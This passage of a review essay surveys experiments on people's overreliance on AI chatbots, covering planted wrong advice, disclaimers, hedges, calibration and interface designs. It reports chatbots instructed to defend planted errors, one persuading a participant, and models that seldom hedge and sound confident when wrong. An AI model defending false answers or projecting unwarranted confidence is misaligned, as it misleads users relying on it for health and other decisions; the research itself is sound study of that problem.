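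Three other physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. These figures include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

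The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group working without AI. The flawed advice may have led physicians away from diagnoses they would otherwise have reached, which would make the chatbot worse than none, or they may only have lacked the help that the other group received. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested a remedy with 72 physicians, but all of them had AI advice too.

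### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a single task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning. Their study included people without AI.

In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions of a type that people often get wrong when they answer quickly. In a classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

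In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which puts the rates defined above at about 7% for underreliance and 80% for overreliance.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, answer right | 71.0% |
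| Chatbot available, answer wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice therefore left people worse off than no advice, which the trial with physicians could not show. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half of its answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow bad advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

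"Surrender" is an interpretation of these results, because the researchers recorded participants' answers but not their thinking. Some participants may have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, which would mean they tried to evaluate the answer and failed, rather than accepting it without thinking.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline to answer when they don't know something. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that texts on the web seldom mention, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong.

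In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the experiment was repeated with prewritten wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, the AI's advice appeared on the screen unprompted, as it does in many search engines, and the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

People with access to the model were also more confident and less accurate. In one experiment, their average confidence rating rose from about 30 to 76, while their accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. People who would otherwise have said they didn't know gave the model's guess as their own answer.

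Financial incentives changed this behaviour only a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they requested advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. They still almost never said "I don't know". People became more careful when errors cost them money, as the rule for checking would predict, but the amount at stake was small.

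### What careless and careful users do

The experiments on film details and trick questions used short answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, mostly students, who worked with a version of GPT-4 and could also use a search engine.

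The participants had 15 minutes for each task. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted a false ranking in the survival task, 11 errors in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. Some errors were subtle, such as the summary's claim that sneezing flushed out "cells" instead of "particulates". For the summary and the trip plan, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the survival task, they compared each person's rankings with and without the chatbot.

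When planning a trip, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed nothing afterwards. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, and one reported having had "a rough outline in my mind".

A group of nine participants in the survival task had doubts but still ended up with high overreliance. They paused, then questioned the chatbot about its ranking, with objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, and it did. One participant discussed the disagreement with it and wrote that "it convinced me". Verification, as Blanchard and colleagues use the term, requires another source, so questioning the chatbot about its own answer does not count.

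These patterns are associations, and some are based on only a few people. The software found 154 clusters of behaviour, but only 18 both passed the researchers' tests and had clearly high or low overreliance. People who paste heavily may be short of time or not very interested in the task, so stopping them from pasting would not necessarily make them read more carefully.

### When the user is the weak link

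Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, with no planted errors, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

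| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

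Results were worse partly because people told the chatbot too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66–73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario.

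The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 medical conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Because users' lists were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions, users must have discarded many good suggestions along with the bad ones. They relied too much on wrong suggestions and too little on correct ones, so making them more distrustful in general would not fix the problem.

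A few participants judged the chatbot by its manner. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another instead held back a symptom, apparently to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on their own but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. A model that asks more questions might bring out some of the symptoms users leave out, but users still could not easily tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

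### Whether relying on a chatbot is reasonable

If a model is right more often than its user, and the user cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, the user does best by accepting them all. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrendering to a model's answers is not inherently irrational, and Marcoccia and colleagues write that following AI advice is usually rational.

The first experiment by Shaw and Nave suggests that relying on a chatbot is more reasonable than the term "surrender" implies. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people with access to it answered about 51% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access would raise their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Leading models are right far more often than that on most everyday questions.

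The 80% overreliance rate overstates the harm done by the chatbot's wrong answers. The planted answers were the intuitive ones, and people without a chatbot still got 54% of the questions wrong, so many who followed bad advice would have made a mistake anyway. As Liu and colleagues note, some researchers count following bad advice as overreliance only if the person would have made a better choice alone. By that definition, the rate would be much lower.

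In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model answered 122 questions on which it had low confidence and got 76 wrong. People who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. But they were no less accurate on those 76 questions than people without help, and they were 17 percentage points more accurate on the other 46.

The strongest evidence that some overreliance is avoidable comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. This means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more distrustful of the chatbot. The experiment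 combined payment and feedback, so it does not show which mattered more.

The benefit of access to the chatbot also disappeared when participants received payment and feedback. They answered 64.2% of questions correctly without the chatbot and 63.3% with it available. A chatbot that is wrong half the time may help only people who are not trying very hard.

To rely on a model sensibly, users also need some idea of how accurate it is on the question they are asking. A model can be right 95% of the time overall and still be nearly always wrong about details of obscure films. Users who have mostly seen it answer correctly have little reason to suspect that it is less accurate on some topics.

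### From planted errors to everyday harm

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly what is wrong and gives every participant the same test, but it makes errors much more common than they are in real use. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group of physicians, on half of Shaw and Nave's questions and on nearly all of the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered the film questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one.

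The overall harm in these experiments therefore does not carry over to daily life, but the overreliance rate might. If people accepted 80% of the wrong answers from a model that was wrong 5% of the time, they would accept four errors per hundred answers. At the same rate, they would accept 40 from Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was wrong half the time.

It is uncertain whether people accept wrong answers more or less often outside the laboratory. Participants had little to lose, often worked under time limits and sometimes used a chatbot instructed to defend its mistakes. People who ask about their own health or field have more reason to be careful and may know more about the subject. But errors are rarer in everyday use, which tends to make people less watchful, and users don't receive feedback after every answer.

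Evidence from ordinary use is limited, and Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies. Fabricated references in published papers show that authors, reviewers and editors miss real errors that no researcher planted. But published papers contain only the fabricated references that nobody caught, so researchers cannot calculate an overreliance rate without also counting the ones that authors removed. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for that rate. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing a car in which people enjoyed using an AI search tool more than ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

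Counting accepted errors can also understate the harm. A student who copies a correct solution does not raise the overreliance rate, but may still be unable to solve the next problem alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study time on maths problems and weaker retention, and interprets this as cognitive surrender among students.

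## Warnings and statements of uncertainty

The easiest remedy for overreliance is to tell people that an answer may be wrong. Chatbots do this in three ways, which give the reader different amounts of information.

| Form | Example | What it has to do to improve a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Make readers check answers in general, since it gives no sign of which ones are wrong |
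| Subject warning | "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", in an answer about chest pain | Make readers more careful with subjects where errors are more likely or do more damage |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems ..." at the start of one answer | Appear mainly on wrong answers, and lead readers to check or reject them |

A fixed notice can change only the reader's general idea of how often the system is wrong, and a reader who already knows that chatbots make mistakes learns nothing from it. A subject warning can raise the reader's estimate of the chance of error, or of the loss an error would cause, for a whole topic, but only a hedge can do so for a single answer.

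### Testing "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the fixed notice in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose between them. The student then read an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the other diagnosis and could switch. One group saw the notice prominently displayed and the other did not.

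Students switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval corresponds to a rate with the notice of between about 8% and 32%. The trial can rule out a very large effect, such as a cut from 15% to 5%, but not a halving or doubling of the switching rate. The word "fail" in the title therefore overstates the result.

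The warning also had little room to reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT, because they rejected most of its advice anyway. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, so a warning would have had much more room to reduce reliance. Because both diagnoses fitted every case, the student trial measured how much advice students took rather than how many errors they accepted.

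The notice may have had one effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen it explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

### Distrusting the source but believing the claim

Even a warning that makes people more suspicious of AI may leave their beliefs about a particular claim unchanged. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 adults in the United States. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Participants read it and rated both their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements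 such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society".

In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article. Before the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. The notice had no significant effect on trust or on agreement with the article's claims. The agreement results were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. For trust, the ratio was only about 1.6, which is weak evidence.

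The longer passage lowered trust in AI, but people who read it agreed with the article about as much as those who had not. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the arguments, so being suspicious of the author did not help them decide which claims to discard.

The second experiment added a 77-word correction, which some participants read after an article containing invented experts and statistics. The correction said that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence. Participants who had also read a passage on the flaws of AI before the article held views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. But the correction alone did not do significantly better than the passage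 alone, so the evidence for preferring one to the other is weak.

A correction also requires knowing that a particular answer is wrong, and a company that knew this would do better to fix the answer. The experiments concerned a contested policy, on which people may already favor one side, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose usually has no opinion to defend.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

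Medical disclaimers became much rarer in chatbots' answers with models released between 2022 and 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from this period 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, repeating each question three times. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

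The starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from another, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a rate of 57.2%. The decline is more convincing because it also appears within one company's products. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

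The count also depends on a narrow definition that excludes advice to see a doctor. In *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B* (2024), ChatGPT-3.5 advised consulting a doctor or other health care provider in 61.4% of its answers, but included a phrase such as "I am not a doctor" in only 10.8% of answers to clinical questions. Sharma and colleagues also used the models through their programming interface, so the figures leave out any fixed notice on a company's website or app.

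Some people want disclaimers in every medical answer, with wording that reflects how serious the problem is. If disclaimers barely change behaviour, though, losing them may not matter much. Denecke and Gabarron (2026) looked for an effect in *But it sounded confident*, a survey of 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to nearly 90% across the eight without one.

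This survey is weak evidence for or against an effect of disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron did not show participants the same answer with and without a disclaimer, so other differences between the exchanges could hide an effect or create the appearance of one. The 89% figure came from an answer that carried a disclaimer but also claimed that "Heartburn is never dangerous", which most participants recognised as inaccurate. They may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was bad.

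The lost disclaimers were probably a poor guide to when readers should be careful. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 81% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025), DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were no more common for the eye problems on which it gave more potentially harmful answers.

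Losing these warnings may still do harm. The trial by Kıyak and colleagues does not rule out a useful effect, and it tested a fixed notice on medical students, who need a reminder that ChatGPT is not a doctor less than patients do. A short warning is also easy to include. But there is a stronger case for warnings with more information than the old ones had. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. None of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared a risky subject with a safer one, so it remains unclear whether people are already more careful with medical answers than with others.

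### Why a hedge has to track error

Unlike general warnings, hedges could distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones, but only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its user has time to check 20 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

| How the chatbot hedges | What the user checks | Errors found | Errors accepted |
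|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 answers at random | 4 | 16 |
| On all 100 answers | 20 answers at random | 4 | 16 |
| On 20 answers, regardless of accuracy | The 20 hedged answers | 4 | 16 |
| On 20 answers, 15 of them wrong | The 20 hedged answers | 15 | 5 |

Hedging on everything is no more useful here than never hedging. It can be worse if the user has no time to check and ignores hedged answers. This user would lose 80 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones with a chatbot that hedges on everything, but would lose only five right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones with the chatbot in the last row.

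Good hedges also make checking worth the effort. Suppose a check costs $5 of the user's time and an undetected error costs $20. If the chatbot hedges on everything, each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $4, which is less than the cost of a check. In the last row, a hedged answer has a 75% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $15, while an unhedged one has about a 6% chance and an expected loss of $1.25, so only the hedged answers are worth checking.

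### "I'm not sure, but ..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) at first seems to contradict this, because hedges helped even though they were unrelated to accuracy. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chose them so that half were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems ...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems ...").

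| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(People without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% is agreement by coincidence.)

Only first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", improved accuracy significantly. But they did not differ significantly from impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", so this is not strong evidence that first-person wording works better.

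The gain came from participants accepting fewer wrong answers. When the AI never hedged, they accepted about 67% of its wrong answers. In the first-person group, they accepted 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge and 48% of those with one. This group also rejected slightly more right answers when they were hedged, 11% instead of 8%. Impersonal hedges increased this underreliance more, from 5% to 17%. Kim and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory.

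The random hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so about half of the checks could find an error. If a model were wrong only 5% of the time, people prompted by random hedges would check 20 answers for each error, and many would soon stop checking.

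People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to leave hedges out, even if they improve users' decisions.

### Models that seldom express doubt

In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested how nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic expressed confidence, and reported the results in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They gave the models 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different instructions. With ordinary instructions, at most about 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. With the other instructions, most of which asked the models to state how certain they were, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a hedge.

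Answers with a confident phrase were wrong 47% of the time, and answers with a hedge were wrong 68% of the time. A hedge was therefore a sign of error, but a much weaker one than in the last row of the example, where the rates were 6% and 75%.

People respond to clear hedges. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about little-known capital cities, along with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer. Participants chose to rely on the chatbot almost 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it used a plain statement such as "The answer is ...". When it hedged, they looked up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. A model that rarely hedges therefore sounds confident even when it doesn't express certainty.

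People may not read milder wording as doubt. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated how confident answers sounded on a scale of 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 for tentative answers and from 4.0 to 5.8 for confident ones. One answer meant to sound tentative began "It's probably just eye strain", which many people would take as reassurance.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of temporarily misleading wording from a chatbot. In a 50-round game, players won a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When the chatbot always worded right answers confidently and hedged wrong ones, players made good decisions 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers within the first 20 rounds. They made good decisions in 76% of the misleading rounds and only 86% of the reliable ones,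 most of which came later. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges, and made good decisions in 66% of the misleading rounds but 98% of the reliable ones.

Misplaced confidence did more lasting damage than misplaced doubt. But each group had only 25 players. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who were not trying, which would tend to raise the scores.

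They trace the shortage of hedges to post-training. The people whose rankings guide this training slightly favour answers that express no doubt. In the comparison data the researchers examined, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Training can magnify this small difference. A publicly available program that predicts such preferences gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. These preferences add to the pressure from accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues described.

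### What models know and what readers think they know

A model can hold information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Internal confidence was the probability that a model assigned to its own answer. Participants read the answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with 301 participants in total.

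The researchers measured two differences between a model's confidence and people's estimates of its accuracy. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

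To test a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence and in three lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. A developer might therefore be able to improve people's judgement without making the model more accurate, by having it express the confidence its probabilities already indicate.

The benefit in everyday use is less clear. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. Honest hedges would be rarer on easier questions. The method also depends on good internal probabilities, which post-training can make less reliable.

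### Newer tests

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted Kim and colleagues' design to test displays of uncertainty instead of hedging phrases. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw doubtful words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

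None of the displays made people more accurate. Participants who saw no display answered 65.7% of questions correctly, compared with 61.7–64.8% for the other groups. Highlighting made people agree with the AI 73% of the time instead of 67%. People who saw scores for each step were less likely to click on links or search the web, perhaps because the answer seemed to have been checked already.

A likely reason for these results is that the uncertainty scores tracked correctness poorly. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, and they note that models often express high confidence in wrong answers. The highlighting also shows how likely the model was to choose a particular word, which may be low simply because there are two equally true ways of putting something. With 48 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

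GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so even this recent test is weak evidence about current models, whose rates of guessing on hard questions range from 4% to 59%. Recent research overviews suggest that the underlying problem has persisted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured decisive answers and used few hedges. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models often express confidence and doubt, but these expressions do not reliably reflect their certainty. The two papers differ on how common hedges are, but in either case readers cannot rely on them.

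*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main target of training and testing. Calibration becomes more important as models work as agents, because agents must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help. If an agent has already acted on a wrong guess, a statement of uncertainty in its final report comes too late to prevent the mistake.

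*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a training method by Eikema and colleagues (2025) that brought models' hedges closer to their actual uncertainty. Chatbots with better hedges may still lose users to competitors, because participants in Kim and colleagues' study were least willing to use the system whose hedges had helped them most.

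## Interfaces that prompt users to check

Besides warning people that an answer may be wrong, designers can make it easier to check with links, quoted passages or highlighting on doubtful words. They can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, for example by asking people to give their own answer first, delaying the advice or leaving part of it out. These obstacles require some effort from everyone, even when the answer is right.

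All these designs can also make people suspicious of good answers, so a design is a clear improvement only if it lowers overreliance without raising underreliance.

### Making people think before they accept

Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice before ChatGPT existed. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

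Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. When the AI was wrong, people using these slower designs removed the ingredient it suggested in 48% of cases and found the right one in 27%, compared with 64% and 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate, even with the slower designs.

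Forcing did not improve results overall, with people finding the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. That drop was roughly five percentage points, from 72% to 67%, as estimated from the averages. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain.

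The benefit also varied between people. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because when the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing than without it.

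A more recent experiment suggests that a design's effect also depends on the kind of thinking it prompts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which a language model presented a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. But participants found the what-if question more helpful, and asking both questions had no clear advantage. The study's research questions did not cover underreliance.

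### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error. They had 400 people each answer two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time.

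The control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation. The other groups saw one of three variations:

- **Reliance disclaimer:** the same advice, followed by a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** the same advice, with red or pink on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** an argument for an answer that never named it, or a calculation without its last step.

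The table counts only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, it counts any movement towards the advice as reliance.

| Design | Overreliance, LSAT | Underreliance, LSAT | Overreliance, jars | Underreliance, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Reliance disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
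| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance on the LSAT questions. They also increased underreliance, meaning that people followed less of the good advice, but those increases were not statistically significant. With the jars, implicit answers significantly raised underreliance, from 9% to 33%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the advice was worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

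Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of harmful advice they followed. The ratio was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because neither the fall in overreliance nor the fall in underreliance was significant by itself. The researchers also made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and we would expect one or two to reach this level by chance.

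None of the designs significantly improved people's final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

The disclaimer seems to have had a larger effect than the fixed notice in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, perhaps because people in the disclaimer study followed more of the advice to begin with. But both results are uncertain enough that the true effects could be similar.

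Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about checking. The researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so if a highlighted word raised a doubt, they had no easy way to settle it. Everyone, including the control group, also answered alone first, which is a form of cognitive forcing. People who go straight to a chatbot might respond differently.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

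*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links help people check answers. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional model, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

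| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Sources only | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Since chatbots usually explain their answers, the most practical comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Sources helped less in that comparison, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by six points and raising acceptance of right answers by two.

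Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click. People who opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time.

The experiment also supports the worry that people treat a link as evidence in itself. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants said the presence of sources made an answer more credible.

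These sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. Links from real chatbots are not always this good, and worse ones could reduce or even reverse the benefit.

Contradictions within an answer may also make people doubt it. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned which ones would, so the difference could be due partly to the questions. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

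Asking the chatbot to reconsider seems less useful. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19.

### Highlighting a doubtful number

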